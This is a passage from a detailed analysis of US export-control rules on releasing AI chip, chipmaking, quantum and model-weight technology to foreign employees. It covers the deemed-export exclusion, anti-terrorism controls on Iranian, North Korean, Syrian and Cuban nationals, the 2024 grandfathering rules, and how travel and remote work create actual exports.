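The exclusion probably survives. It dates from 2022, so undoing a 2025 rule is no reason to remove it. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes the new provisions as amendments to the existing regional-stability requirements. Without the exclusion, companies would also have needed licences for Chinese chip designers across the United States from the day of publication. According to the summary, data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. It would be odd for BIS to make a larger change for employers with no transition period and no mention in the summary.

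Law firms did not report a change, but this is weaker evidence because their notices deal mostly with data centres and chip factories. An employer that relies on the exclusion should check the published rule (Federal Register document 2026-23529) or the current eCFR to confirm that (a)(6)(iv) is still there and still refers to subparagraphs (i) to (iii). BIS could keep that sentence but put a new requirement in a paragraph the sentence does not mention.

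If the exclusion's wording is unchanged, it also covers nationals of the five added countries, because their requirement is within subparagraph (iii). Any employer could then show AI chip technology to Indonesian or Brazilian engineers in the United States without a regional-stability licence. The Secretary of Commerce can add further countries, and the exclusion would cover their nationals too if BIS lists them in the same place. Whether it covers Emirati engineers depends on where in § 742.6 BIS put the separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates.

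### BIS's reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave no reason for the exclusion when it announced it in the 2022 preamble. It did give detailed reasons there for the control itself, saying that China was using advanced computing for military decision-making, for designing and testing weapons, including nuclear weapons, and for surveillance. BIS also explained the licence requirement for designs that leave China, citing past cases in which chips designed by Chinese companies were diverted back to China and supported its military modernisation. The January 2023 answers repeat that the control does not apply to deemed exports, again without explaining why.

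Any explanation is therefore an inference, but BIS most likely wanted to avoid disrupting American chip companies, which employ many engineers from China. Paragraph (a)(10), added in September 2024, offers some support for this. It exempts many foreign employees and contractors who already worked for the companies concerned on 6 September 2024, and it also covers later versions of the same technology. That cut-off date would make sense if BIS wanted to keep existing teams together. But (a)(10) applies to other technology, and BIS wrote it two years after the exclusion.

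BIS may also have excluded deemed exports to postpone a difficult question. It issued the 2022 rule without first asking for comments, to address "immediate concerns", and the exclusion was the quickest way to avoid a large number of licence applications. Its request for comments a year later fits this explanation.

The rule's stated purpose does not explain the exclusion. BIS wrote in 2022 that China's ability to produce advanced chips at home would be contrary to US national security, and an engineer who returns to China knowing how to design an AI processor could add to that ability. BIS does not mention considering this risk or judging it acceptable in the preamble's discussion of the new control.

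### What the exclusion leaves in force

The exclusion removes only the licence requirements in subparagraphs (i) to (iii). The other reasons for control on the same technology still apply, including the anti-terrorism control, which is why the Iranian engineer still needs a licence. If a file of AI chip design data also includes the recipe for making gate-all-around transistors, the company has to check the recipe under paragraph (a)(10), and a Chinese engineer may need a licence to see it.

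The technology also remains classified under 3E001 after the release. The engineer in California may read the file, but she or anyone else in the company needs a licence to send it to her former classmate in Shenzhen.

Restrictions on named people and organisations are in part 744 of the EAR, not § 742.6, so the exclusion does not affect them. The best known is the Entity List, which names people and organisations that BIS considers a risk. Exporters need a licence to supply them. Other lists include the Denied Persons List and the Military End-User List. Very few employees are on these lists themselves, and the more common problem is an engineer or visiting researcher who still works for a listed organisation. The 2022 rule extended the restrictions on 28 Chinese entities already on the Entity List, four of which BIS had linked to supercomputers believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities.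 If an American company knows that a visitor will pass a design to one of these entities, it cannot treat the release as an ordinary deemed export to a Chinese citizen, because the technology's real destination is the listed entity.

End-use rules, which are also in part 744, depend on what someone will do with an item. The November rule added one, the § 744.24 control on data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster note that this control covers software and technology as well as chips. It should rarely affect staff in the United States, because a chip designer who reads a file in California is not receiving it for use in a data centre abroad. The older rule in § 744.23(a)(3), which BIS now interprets more broadly, covers only hardware, so it does not apply to deemed exports, which never involve hardware.

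Another end-use rule, section 744.6, restricts what "US persons" may do to support advanced chip factories in China. In its January 2023 answers, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted anyone in the United States as a US person for this purpose. The rule therefore covers the Chinese engineer in California, even though she is a foreign person when her employer shows her a design. As BIS described the rule then, she needs a licence to authorise a delivery of chipmaking items to an advanced factory in China or Macau, or to service equipment there, even if the EAR do not otherwise cover the items. She can read the design of a 3A090.a chip without a licence, but she needs one to approve a shipment of Japanese machine parts to an advanced chip factory in Shanghai. Clerical work, such as arranging a shipment that someone else has approved, does not need a licence.

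## The anti-terrorism control and the nationals it covers

The Chinese engineer in California can open the chip design because § 742.6 lifts the regional-stability requirement for her. BIS wrote no exclusion for staff into the anti-terrorism (AT) control on the same file, so that control still applies to an Iranian colleague. It restricts exports to a few countries, chiefly those the State Department designates as state sponsors of terrorism.

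### How the control works

Most entries on the Commerce Control List are marked "AT Column 1" or, less often, "AT Column 2". The country sections in part 742 set out which destinations need a licence. In the text that the Bureau of Industry and Security published as current on 17 January 2026, § 742.8 requires a licence to export to Iran any item whose entry has either mark, and § 742.19 does the same for North Korea. Section 742.9 covers Syria, but its last paragraph says that § 746.9, in the part of the EAR on embargoes, governs.

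The anti-terrorism control applies to foreign staff without special wording, because releasing technology to an Iranian citizen in Texas already counts as an export to Iran. The sections on Iran and North Korea contain no exclusion for such releases.

The Syrian rule explicitly mentions deemed exports. Under the February 2026 text on CustomsMobile's *§ 746.9*, an employer needs a licence to release any technology or source code on the control list to a Syrian national. It doesn't need one to release technology that is subject to the EAR but not on the list.

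AT controls cover so many of the less sensitive items on the control list that the performance thresholds for AI chips matter much less for these nationals. Whether the design of an arithmetic unit shared with a gaming chip is 3E001 technology may decide which exclusions apply to a Chinese engineer. For an Iranian engineer the classification hardly matters, because AT controls also apply to 3E991 technology. Even for a student chip far below the 3A090 limits, the university probably needs a licence before an Iranian doctoral student works on it, if the project is not fundamental research and the group keeps the design private.

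The regulations still base these controls on two sections of the Export Administration Act of 1979. Congress has repealed the Act, but a 2018 statute kept the existing terrorism designations in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Syria's State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation*. Section 6(j) required controls on exports that could add significantly to a designated country's military potential or help it support terrorism, and BIS must notify Congress 30 days before it licenses such an export. The State Department has applied that section mainly to military, police, intelligence and other sensitive users. Section 6(a) is the basis for controls on exports to everyone else, which would normally include an engineer at a commercial chip company.

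### BIS's answer on AI chip technology

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its first answers to exporters' questions about the 2022 chip controls three weeks after announcing them. An answer on deemed exports, dated 28 October 2022 and repeated word for word in January 2023, confirmed that the regional-stability controls exclude deemed exports. BIS added that the same entries, with their technology and software, are also under anti-terrorism (AT) controls, which "are not exempt from deemed export/reexport requirements". Deemed exports to "persons from AT-countries", which BIS listed as Iran, North Korea and Syria, therefore require a licence.

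A law firm's summary in National Law Review (2022) reported that the AT controls require a licence to export or transfer items "to or within" the three countries. That is true but omits the word "persons", so an employer who read only the summary could think the rule covers shipments but not an Iranian engineer in its own office.

"Persons from" a country is also loose wording, because the rules go by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A North Korean who has resettled in Seoul and holds South Korean citizenship therefore counts as South Korean. Refugees and people granted asylum are exempt, which helps many Syrians and Cubans in the United States, but someone whose asylum claim is still pending remains a foreign person.

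### Why Cuba is missing

Cuba is on the State Department's list of state sponsors of terrorism. *US removes Syria from terrorism sponsor designation after 47 years* (Watkins, 2026) names Iran, Cuba and North Korea as the countries still on the list after Syria's removal in August 2026. BIS's answer leaves Cuba out because the EAR restrict exports to Cuba through the embargo rules in part 746, which cover more items than the control list does. Part 742 has no anti-terrorism section for Cuba, and § 742.1(c) refers exporters to part 746.

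The drafting history explains part of this. In 2009, the introduction to part 742 in BIS's *Control Policy—CCL Based Controls* still listed Cuba among the countries under section 6(j) controls. The United States took Cuba off the terrorism list in 2015 and put it back in January 2021, but the January 2026 text of the same paragraph lists only Iran, North Korea and Syria.

Despite the omission, an employer needs a licence to release listed technology such as 3E001 to a Cuban citizen, as it does for an Iranian. The release counts as an export to Cuba, and the embargo covers that technology. For Cuba, the licence requirement and the review policy are in part 746.

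### Syria and Sudan

The State Department issued its first list of state sponsors of terrorism on 29 December 1979, naming Syria, Iraq, Libya and South Yemen. The other three came off the list between 1990 and 2006, according to the Bourse & Bazaar Foundation's *U.S. Removes Last Major Legal Barrier to Syria's Economic Reintegration* (2026). The State Department rescinded Syria's designation on 24 August 2026, after the fall of the Assad government and a 45-day notice to Congress.

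The rescission did not change the EAR. Steptoe's *US Rescinds Syria's State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation* (2026) noted that Syria remained under AT controls and in Country Group E:1, the EAR's list of terrorism-supporting countries. The State Department eased its own arms-export rules for Syria on 1 October, but on 16 October Steptoe's *Important ITAR Update For Syria* (2026) reported that BIS had issued no matching rule. The changes that Holland & Knight and Morrison Foerster describe in the November rule concern AI chips, data centres, chip designers and factories, not Syria's status.

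An employer should therefore assume that it still needs a licence for a Syrian engineer unless the current eCFR shows otherwise. Baker McKenzie's *US Rescinds Syria's State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation* (2026) likewise advises applying the existing requirements to exports to Syria generally until BIS publishes its amendments.

An earlier licence exception, Syria Peace and Prosperity, does not help employers share chip designs with Syrian staff either. BIS created it in September 2025, and it covers only EAR99 items, which have no entry on the control list. Employers could already share unlisted technology with Syrian staff under § 746.9.

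BIS will probably lift the requirement. In *President Trump Announces Initiation of Recission of Syria's Designation* (2026), Thompson Hine expected the end of the designation to lead to the removal of AT controls. But if BIS takes Syria out of Group E:1 and leaves the deemed-export sentence in § 746.9, employers will still need licences for Syrian engineers. If it also deletes that sentence, a Syrian engineer will be in the same position as a Chinese engineer for AI chip technology, because the regional-stability exclusion covers every nationality. Neither amendment would excuse an employer that released technology without a licence while the old rule was in force.

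Sudan has already gone through this change. The United States rescinded Sudan's designation in December 2020, and BIS amended the EAR the following month. In 2009, part 742 had an anti-terrorism section for Sudan, § 742.10. The 2026 text no longer has that section, although § 742.1(d) still cites its number and a supplement still contains a few review policies for Sudan. Neither creates a licence requirement.

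| Country | On the terrorism list? | Rule that covers its nationals | Licence to see unpublished AI chip technology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Yes | § 742.8 and part 746 | Yes |
| North Korea | Yes | § 742.19 and part 746 | Yes |
| Syria | Not since 24 August 2026 | § 746.9 | Yes, at least until 16 October 2026 |
| Cuba | Yes | Embargo in part 746 | Yes |
| Sudan | Not since December 2020 | No anti-terrorism section | No, as for a Chinese national |

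### What the 2022 rule changed for these nationals

Adding 3A090 to the control list in October 2022 changed very little for the nationals covered by the anti-terrorism (AT) control. Before then, technology for a data-centre processor that fell below the older thresholds generally came under 3E991 or, for products with encryption, 5E992. Both entries carry AT controls, so an American company already needed a licence to show such a design to an Iranian or a North Korean.

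In 2009 guidance, BIS told exporters that they needed a licence to release any listed technology or source code to a Syrian national. The North Korean rules were already far stricter than anything aimed at AI chips. BIS generally refuses to license exports to North Korea of microprocessors that perform half a billion operations per second. The H100 performs about two million times as many at 16-bit precision.

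The difference between the two engineers therefore predates the AI chip controls. In September 2022 a company needed a licence to show a typical AI chip design to the Iranian engineer but not to the Chinese one. By the next month BIS had imposed strict new limits on shipments to China, but neither engineer's position had changed. The exclusion kept the new control from applying to staff, and the October answer restated a requirement that many employers already had.

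The rule did make some small differences. If a company had correctly treated a design or program as unlisted and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then brought it under a new entry, a Syrian employee who could see it without a licence in September needed one for further material in October. Companies also had to reclassify files from 3E991 to 3E001. According to BIS, licences it had already issued stayed valid until they expired, unless it suspended or revoked a particular licence or added conditions to it.

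### Technology received before October 2022

Under BIS's grandfathering rule, given in the same answer, a person needs no new licence for technology they lawfully received before the new entries took effect, but does need one for different technology.

Because of the word "lawfully", this rule helps few people. Chinese, Indian or British engineers did not need it, because the exclusion already covered them. An Iranian who had read 3E991 designs without a licence could not use it, because that release was illegal. The rule helps only people who had a licence for the older classification or who received technology while it was still unlisted.

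Suppose BIS licensed a company in 2021 to share the design of one processor with an Iranian engineer. After October 2022 she may keep using what she learned, and rereading the same files gives her no new technology. If the company redesigns the arithmetic units for a successor chip, the new design is different technology, so the company has to check whether the 2021 licence covers it and apply for a new one if it does not. A file in which only the comments have changed needs no new authorisation. A change that raises the chip's speed is probably different technology, but BIS's answer gives no test for the cases in between.

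Unlike the 2024 clause in § 742.6(a)(10), the 2022 rule does not extend to later versions of the same technology, so an employer should not assume that an engineer can keep working on a project when it moves to a newer version.

### How BIS reviews applications

A licence requirement is a much heavier burden where BIS usually refuses applications. For Iran, § 742.8 sets a general policy of denial. It also incorporates the Iran-Iraq Arms Non-Proliferation Act of 1992, which requires BIS to deny licences for items it controls to Iran for national-security or foreign-policy reasons, unless the President grants a waiver or the contract is old enough to be exempt. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) also runs an embargo on Iran, but an export that OFAC has authorised needs no separate BIS licence.

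For North Korea, BIS generally denies applications for a long list of items, including everything it controls for national-security reasons and basic chipmaking equipment under 3B991. BIS reviews applications for other items case by case when neither the user nor the use is military. AI chip technology might formally qualify for case-by-case review, since the list names microprocessors but not the know-how for designing them. Even so, BIS is unlikely to approve the release of an AI chip's design when it would refuse to export a far slower chip.

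The policy for Syria is the most lenient of the three. OFAC's *Sanctions and Export Controls Relief for Syria* (2026) confirms case-by-case review for dual-use exports that do not qualify for easier treatment.

These policies were written with shipments in mind, and BIS has not always applied them to staff. From May 2004, BIS had a general policy of denial for exports to Syria (Federal Register, 2025), but its 2009 guidance promised case-by-case review of applications to release technology to Syrian nationals. The policy of denial for Iran does not mention deemed exports, so § 742.8 alone is not enough reason to treat an application for an Iranian employee as hopeless.

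### Whether purpose explains the difference

The two controls have different official purposes. Under the regional-stability control in § 742.6, BIS considers whether an export could strengthen a country's armed forces enough to upset a region's military balance, while the AT sections support US foreign policy towards governments that sponsor terrorism.

These purposes plausibly explain the treatment of staff. On this view, the chip control is mainly about computing power, and a Chinese engineer who reads a file in California moves no computing power to China. An anti-terrorism control targets a government itself and denies it almost everything on the list, down to slow microprocessors, so it makes sense to restrict the release of technology to its nationals as well as shipments to the country.

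I don't think the regulations support this. The AT rules also include a test of whether an export could add significantly to a country's military potential, including its military logistics, which is close to the regional-stability test. Know-how matters at least as much as hardware to a country's military potential. The exclusions also don't match the reasons for control. Section 742.4(a)(4) controls certain chipmaking machines and their technology for national-security reasons, and it excludes deemed exports just as the regional-stability control on the same machines does. But § 742.6(a)(10), which is also a regional-stability control, has only a partial exclusion.

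The order of events is a better explanation. The AT requirement for Iranian, North Korean and Syrian staff was already in force when BIS wrote the chip rule, so keeping it took no new drafting. To exempt those nationals, BIS would have had to loosen a long-standing control on state sponsors of terrorism in a rule meant to tighten controls, for the benefit of a few employees. The chip control was new, so BIS could leave staff out of it from the start.

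The statutes probably did not require this result. Mondaq's *The United States Removes Syria From The State Sponsors Of Terrorism List* (2026) cites section 1754(c) of the Export Control Reform Act as the current basis for restricting "certain dual-use exports" to designated countries. The mandatory control in part 742 applies mainly to sensitive users, and an engineer at a commercial chip company is not normally one. The 1992 Act on Iran governs how BIS decides licence applications, not whether an employer has to apply. BIS could probably have exempted at least some of these engineers, but its published answers do not suggest that it considered doing so.

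## Chip technology that does need a licence for Chinese nationals

Under the EAR, a licence requirement for technology covers foreign staff unless BIS writes an exclusion for them. BIS did so for AI chips, but most other controls on chip technology have a narrower exclusion or none. A Chinese engineer who may read the design of a data-centre processor without a licence can still need one to see the design of a gaming card's core or the process for making a modern transistor.

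### National-security controls

The national-security (NS) controls in § 742.4 are the broadest example. BIS's *Control Policy* (part 742, as current on 17 January 2026) applies them to items that could contribute significantly to another country's military potential. Most of these items come from the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 governments coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods.

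Items under NS Column 1 need a licence for every country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. NS Column 2 exempts a longer list of allies. Neither control has an exclusion for deemed exports. Most NS technology for chips is in Column 1, so the requirement applies to German and Indian engineers as well as Chinese ones. For nationals of many friendly countries, but not of China, an employer can instead use License Exception TSR, which requires the employee to promise in writing not to pass the technology on to restricted countries.

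Whether an NS control applies to 3E001 technology depends on the chip it is for. BIS controls the technology for 3A090 chips only for regional-stability and anti-terrorism reasons, but adds NS Column 1 when the technology is for chips in 3A001. That older entry includes radiation-hardened chips, very fast analogue-to-digital converters and the largest FPGAs, which customers can reconfigure after manufacture. AMD, which sells both AI processors and large FPGAs, could show a Chinese engineer data-centre know-how that falls only under the AI chip controls without a licence, but it would need one to show her the technology for an FPGA above the 3A001 limits.

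The rules split chipmaking equipment in a similar way. The deemed-export exclusion in § 742.4(a)(4) covers only the technology in 3E992 and a list of machines, many of them for etching, deposition and lithography. Ion implanters, which shoot charged atoms into a wafer to change how it conducts, are in 3B001.b, which is not on that list. If an implanter meets the limits of 3B001.b, the ordinary NS control covers the technology for building it, and sharing that technology with a Chinese engineer requires a licence.

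BIS grants such licences. For NS items going to China, it has a general policy of approving applications for civil users and uses, and a presumption of denial if the item would contribute materially to weapons systems. It also considers the risk of diversion to the military and the reliability of the people involved. An engineer who designs commercial chips in the United States fits the civil category reasonably well, though BIS wrote the policy with shipments in mind.

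### Processor cores and 3E002

The NS entry most likely to affect an AI chip designer is 3E002, which covers technology for developing or producing certain processor cores. Its wording in the 2025 control list applies to cores with an arithmetic logic unit that handles at least 32 bits at a time and any one of these features:

- a vector unit that can do more than two calculations on floating-point vectors at once
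- more than four 64-bit floating-point results per clock cycle
- more than eight 16-bit fixed-point multiply-accumulate results per clock cycle

The whole entry is under NS Column 1 and has no deemed-export exclusion. BIS amended other parts of the control list on 19 November 2026, so an employer should check the entry in the current eCFR before relying on these figures.

The limits in 3E002 apply to each core, whereas those in 3A090 apply to the performance of the whole chip. Nvidia's H100 performs about 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second. With 132 cores running at about 2 billion cycles per second, that is roughly 130 operations per core per cycle, or 65 results if each multiply-add counts as one, compared with a limit of four. A gaming card may do little 64-bit arithmetic, but its cores still process long vectors of 32-bit numbers, so its core designs can fall under 3E002 even when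 the card is far below the 3A090 limits.

The entry covers the cores of microprocessors, microcomputers and microcontrollers, and the EAR describe a microprocessor as a chip that can execute general-purpose instructions from external storage. A modern graphics core runs compiled programs from memory, so the entry probably covers it. A fixed block of multipliers with no instructions of its own is less clearly covered, although a note to the entry includes digital signal processors and digital array processors. Other notes exempt multimedia extensions and cores made at 130 nanometres or above with no more than five metal layers.

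The heading of 3E002 excludes technology that 3E001 already controls. If the design of a core is "required" for a 3A090 chip, it falls under 3E001, so only the AI chip controls apply and a Chinese engineer may see it without a licence. A design that is not "required" for the chip's total performance falls outside 3E001, and 3E002 probably controls it.

A company that uses the same arithmetic unit in gaming and data-centre chips could therefore face stricter rules for its staff if it won a looser classification under one entry. If it persuaded BIS that the unit's design is not "required" technology, the design would lose the benefit of the AI chip exclusion, and the company could need a licence for its Chinese engineers.

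The literal reading would also, strangely, let a Chinese engineer study a core developed only for a company's fastest data-centre processor without a licence, but not a slower core from a gaming card. BIS's October 2022 answer on deemed exports covers only the regional-stability and anti-terrorism controls, so it does not resolve the overlap. The wording suggests that a core developed solely for a 3A090 chip is 3E001 technology. If the core also appears in products below the 3A090 limits, an employer should assume that 3E002 applies unless BIS classifies the technology differently.

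Before the Chinese engineer in California opens the RTL code for a data-centre processor's arithmetic units, her employer therefore also needs to check where else it uses them. It needs no licence if the units belong only to that processor, but it probably needs one if the same core is in its gaming chips. This was also true before October 2022, so at that time she could see AI chip designs without a licence only if they were outside 3E002.

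In practice the answer varies with the engineer's job:

| Unpublished material | Likely entry | Licence for a Chinese engineer? |
|---|---|---|
| Core developed only for a 3A090 chip | 3E001 for 3A090 | Probably not |
| Core shared with a gaming chip | 3E002 | Probably yes |
| On-chip network that feeds a 3A090 chip's cores | 3E001 for 3A090 | No |
| Design of a large FPGA in 3A001 | 3E001 for 3A001 | Yes |

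Technology for small research chips can also need a licence. A core with a four-by-four array of 16-bit multipliers produces 16 results per cycle, twice the limit in 3E002, even though the chip's TPP is tiny. Unless the project is fundamental research, a university that checks only TPP could therefore miss a licence requirement.

### Encryption in AI chips

The encryption entries, which cover some AI chips and servers, add a national-security (NS) control. In the eCFR control list, entries such as 5A004 and 5D002 carry NS Column 1 for every item, and the technology entry, 5E002, is also under NS Column 1. The AI chip exclusion removes the regional-stability requirement but not the NS requirement, so classifying a design under 5E002 instead of 3E001 can change whether sharing it with a Chinese engineer requires a licence.

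License Exception ENC often solves this problem by letting US companies share encryption technology with foreign employees, contractors and interns for internal use, including developing new products, unless they are nationals of a few embargoed countries. Section 740.2(a)(9)(ii) places extra restrictions on licence exceptions for the AI versions, so the employer has to check that ENC is still available for the particular file. ENC does not authorise the release of technology that falls under 3E002.

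### The September 2024 rule

In September 2024, BIS (2024) added 18 entries to the control list, covering advanced chips, quantum computers and metal 3D printers, and tightened some existing ones. Allied governments had adopted similar controls, but the Wassenaar Arrangement had not. BIS therefore put each item under two worldwide licence requirements, a national-security control in § 742.4(a)(5) and a regional-stability control in § 742.6(a)(10). Most of the new entries have codes with a 9 in the third position and a digit from 0 to 7 in the fourth, such as 3E905.

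3E905 covers technology for making gate-all-around transistors, the type that factories use at about 2 nanometres. A transistor's gate turns the current in a channel on and off. In the previous design the gate touches three sides of the channel, but in a gate-all-around transistor it surrounds several thin stacked sheets, which gives better control of the current. A factory has to etch sideways between the sheets to build the stack, and BIS cited this step when it tightened its controls on etching machines.

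Entry 3E905 leaves out chip layouts and the tools for producing them, so an engineer who designs an AI processor for a 2-nanometre factory does not usually see the technology it controls, but an engineer who adjusts the factory's etching recipe does.

BIS set several different rules for staff in § 742.6(a)(10)(ii), and § 742.4(a)(5)(ii) largely repeats them. The first section is current as of 8 June 2026 and the second as of 17 January 2026.

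The limited exclusion depends on nationality. As eCFR sets it out, employers need no licence under these controls to share the listed technology with foreign staff, unless a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency is in Country Group D:1 or D:5. China is in both groups, and Russia is too. An employer can thus show gate-all-around technology to a new engineer from India or France, but not to one from China. Besides 3E905, the list includes:

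- technology for masks used in extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on a wafer
- software that extracts chip layout data (3D907)
- certain technology for scanning electron microscopes
- technology for quantum computers and their components

The grandfather clause covers people who were already employed on 6 September 2024, including contractors and recent hires, if they are not on a restricted-party list. It also covers future versions of the same technology, so a Chinese engineer who was working on lithography masks that day can continue through later generations without a licence or a report to BIS. The clause is worded in terms of employment on that date, but in its explanation BIS refers to staff who "already have access" to the technology. The wording therefore supports a company that moves a long-serving Chinese employee from accounting software to mask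 design, but the company should ask BIS before relying on it.

The clause does not apply to 3E905 technology for nationals of D:1 and D:5 countries, so BIS issued a general licence instead.

### The general licence for gate-all-around technology

Paragraph (f)(2) of General Order No. 6, in part 736 of the EAR, is a general licence, so companies that meet its conditions do not need to apply. It lets them continue to share 3E905 technology, including future versions, with nationals of China and other D:1 or D:5 countries who were already employed on 6 September 2024. It excludes people on restricted-party lists.

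Unlike the grandfather clause, the general licence comes with a reporting duty. Under § 743.7, BIS required a first report by 5 November 2024 and one every year after that. Companies must also keep records and follow the order's restrictions on end uses and end users. In its comments on the rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, noted that companies must also report when a covered employee leaves, voluntarily or not, and asked BIS to clarify the reporting requirements (SIA, 2024).

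BIS said that chip companies struggle to hire and keep foreign experts, and that it wanted to avoid disrupting the supply chain. It also reasoned that companies have strong commercial motives to protect this technology through access limits, vetting and confidentiality agreements. The reports let the government see which foreign staff work with the technology.

A Chinese process engineer who joined a chip factory in March 2024 can thus keep working on gate-all-around transistors while the company reports her access. One who applied in March 2025 needs an individual licence. BIS reviews applications for D:1 and D:5 destinations under this control with a presumption of denial, so the factory can hardly recruit new Chinese specialists. This policy is much harsher than the ordinary NS policy for Chinese civil users.

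It is less clear whether the general licence covers an engineer who changes employer. BIS described those covered as people "already employed by entities" on the cut-off date, which does not expressly tie them to one company. But the licence is meant to continue existing access, and a duty to report departures suggests BIS expects that access to end when the person leaves. A new employer should apply for a licence unless BIS confirms that it does not need one.

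The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2024) published a flowchart that sorts engineers by hiring date and then by nationality. It leaves out nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, a sensible precaution because the 2024 items are also under anti-terrorism controls, which neither the limited exclusion nor the grandfather clause removes.

### Quantum technology and etching machines

BIS treated quantum companies more leniently. It judged that requiring licences for Chinese and other D:1 or D:5 staff would be "devastating" to progress in the field, which has too few experts. Temporary residents earn more than half of the related US degrees. Paragraph (f)(3) of the same order therefore authorises the release of quantum technology and software to nationals of these countries, regardless of when they were hired.

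The rule affects some chip designers because the quantum entries include chips that work at 4.5 kelvin or below, close to absolute zero. These chips can sit next to a quantum processor inside its refrigerator and control it. Chinese nationals, including new hires, can design them, but the employer must report their access every year under § 743.8 and report a departure within 30 days. BIS can still impose a licence requirement on a particular person, and it has asked for comments on what would happen if it withdrew the general licence.

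BIS wrote that it lacked comparable information for metal 3D printing technology, and it issued no general licence, so new Chinese staff need individual licences. BIS's evidence of a staff shortage in only one of the two fields seems to have decided the matter more than any difference in military importance.

Technology for two kinds of dry-etching machine, which remove material with gas or plasma instead of liquid, is fully excluded from deemed-export licensing. One of them does the sideways etching that gate-all-around transistors need. BIS said the exclusion was for consistency with its October 2023 rule, which had already excluded this technology. A newly hired Chinese engineer may therefore learn how to build the etching machine without a licence, but needs one to learn the factory's process for making transistors with it.

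The exclusion appears in § 742.6(a)(10)(ii)(B)(2) for the regional-stability control, but BIS's January 2026 copy of § 742.4(a)(5) has no matching paragraph for the NS control on the same technology. BIS said in its 2024 explanation that the exclusion applies to both controls. The NS text also has a paragraph (1) but no (2), which suggests an omission. An equipment maker should get written confirmation from BIS, because the gap could leave an NS licence requirement in force.

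The November 2026 rule probably did not change these arrangements, because the Bureau of Industry and Security did not list part 736 of the EAR, which holds the general licences, among the parts it amended. It did amend parts 742 and 743, so employers should recheck the exclusions and the reporting sections.

### AI model weights

Entry 4E091, the AI Diffusion Rule's short-lived control on model weights, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it did not cover models whose weights were widely available, or closed models less powerful than the most powerful widely available model.

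Section 742.6(a)(13) required a licence to export the weights to any country. It excluded deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or in certain allied countries. The EAR define such an employee as someone with a job lasting at least a year, or a long-term contractor who works full time and only for the company, at its premises, under its direction and under a confidentiality agreement. A contractor's staffing agency must have no role in the work.

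This exclusion depended on the employer and the type of job, not on the engineer's nationality. A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at an American AI laboratory could have received the weights without a licence under this control. A French researcher visiting the same laboratory for three months would have needed a licence, as would a permanent employee at the US office of a company headquartered in a country not on the list. The gate-all-around rules would instead require a licence for a newly hired Chinese employee but not for the French visitor.

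The control had no practical effect because BIS decided not to enforce it before the general compliance date, which GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives as 15 May 2025. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler gave enforcement officials that instruction. Morrison Foerster confirm that the November 2026 rule removed 4E091, so a laboratory no longer has to sort its staff under this exclusion. The control remains an example of how BIS could limit access to AI technology without singling out Chinese nationals.

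### Four designs

The table compares how the current rules treat a Chinese national who is not a green card holder, refugee or asylee. It uses the January 2026 text of § 742.4, the June 2026 text of § 742.6, the general licence of September 2024 and the 2025 wording of 3E002. Quantum technology would fall between the second and third rows, because it has a partial exclusion and a general licence that requires reporting and also covers new staff.

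| Design | Example | Employed on 6 September 2024 | Hired later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion | 3E001 technology for a 3A090 chip | No licence | No licence |
| Partial exclusion | 3E001 technology for extreme-ultraviolet masks | No licence, under the grandfather clause | Individual licence |
| Grandfathering with reporting | 3E905 gate-all-around process technology | General licence, with reports to BIS | Individual licence |
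| No exclusion | 3E002 technology for a processor core | Individual licence | Individual licence |

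## Staff and files that cross a border

The rules for the Chinese engineer in California apply only when she reads the file in the United States. If she opens the same AI chip design on a business trip to Shenzhen, that is an actual export, and her employer needs a licence because the regional-stability exclusion covers only deemed exports and deemed reexports. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (part 734, as current on 17 August 2026), an actual export is any shipment or transmission out of the United States, including taking an item out "in any manner". Carrying the design out on a laptop, emailing it abroad and showing it to someone abroad on a video call all count.

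An actual export depends on where the file goes, so an American engineer who takes the design to Shenzhen needs the same licence as a Chinese one. A deemed export happens only when a foreign person sees or hears the technology, but copying a file to a server in Shenzhen is an actual export even if a backup system does it and nobody there opens the file.

The exclusion for object code appears only in the definition of a deemed export, so it does not apply to actual exports. A Chinese engineer may run her company's compiled AI chip simulator in California, but if she copies it to her laptop and flies to Shanghai with it, she is exporting 3D001 software.

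The table covers an unpublished 3A090.a design and only the regional-stability control. It assumes that the November rule left the exclusion in place.

| What happens | Type of export | Licence? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese engineer opens the file in California | Deemed export to China | No |
| She logs in from Shenzhen and opens it | Actual export to China | Yes |
| An American colleague carries an unencrypted copy to Shenzhen | Actual export to China | Yes |
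| A backup system copies it, unencrypted, to a server in Shenzhen | Actual export to China | Yes |
| She opens it in the company's Tokyo office | Actual export to Japan and deemed reexport to China | No |

The answer for Tokyo depends on the list of destinations in the November rule, which does not include Japan. Singapore is on the list, for design files as well as chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the exemption for recipients headquartered in the United States requires the exporter to file monthly reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule describes this exemption in terms of semiconductors, so an American company should check how it applies to design files before sending any to its own Singapore office.

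Other files on the same laptop may face stricter controls. A processor core design controlled under 3E002 needs a licence or a licence exception even for Japan, because national-security controls apply to almost every country.

### Travel and remote work

Section 734.13(c) treats an export that passes through one country on its way to another as an export to the final destination, so a connection in Hong Kong does not make a trip to Tokyo an export to China. A two-day stop in Hong Kong for meetings is harder to describe as transit. The EAR have licence exceptions for temporary exports and travellers' baggage, but § 740.2 limits which exceptions cover AI chip items, so these may not apply.

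Remote work leads to unauthorised exports more easily than travel, because nobody has to carry any files. Suppose the engineer goes to Shanghai to renew her visa and the consulate takes two months. If she logs in to the company's server from there, every controlled design she opens is an actual export to China. Under § 734.15(b), she needs authorisation to release the technology to herself, just as a colleague would need it to send her the file.

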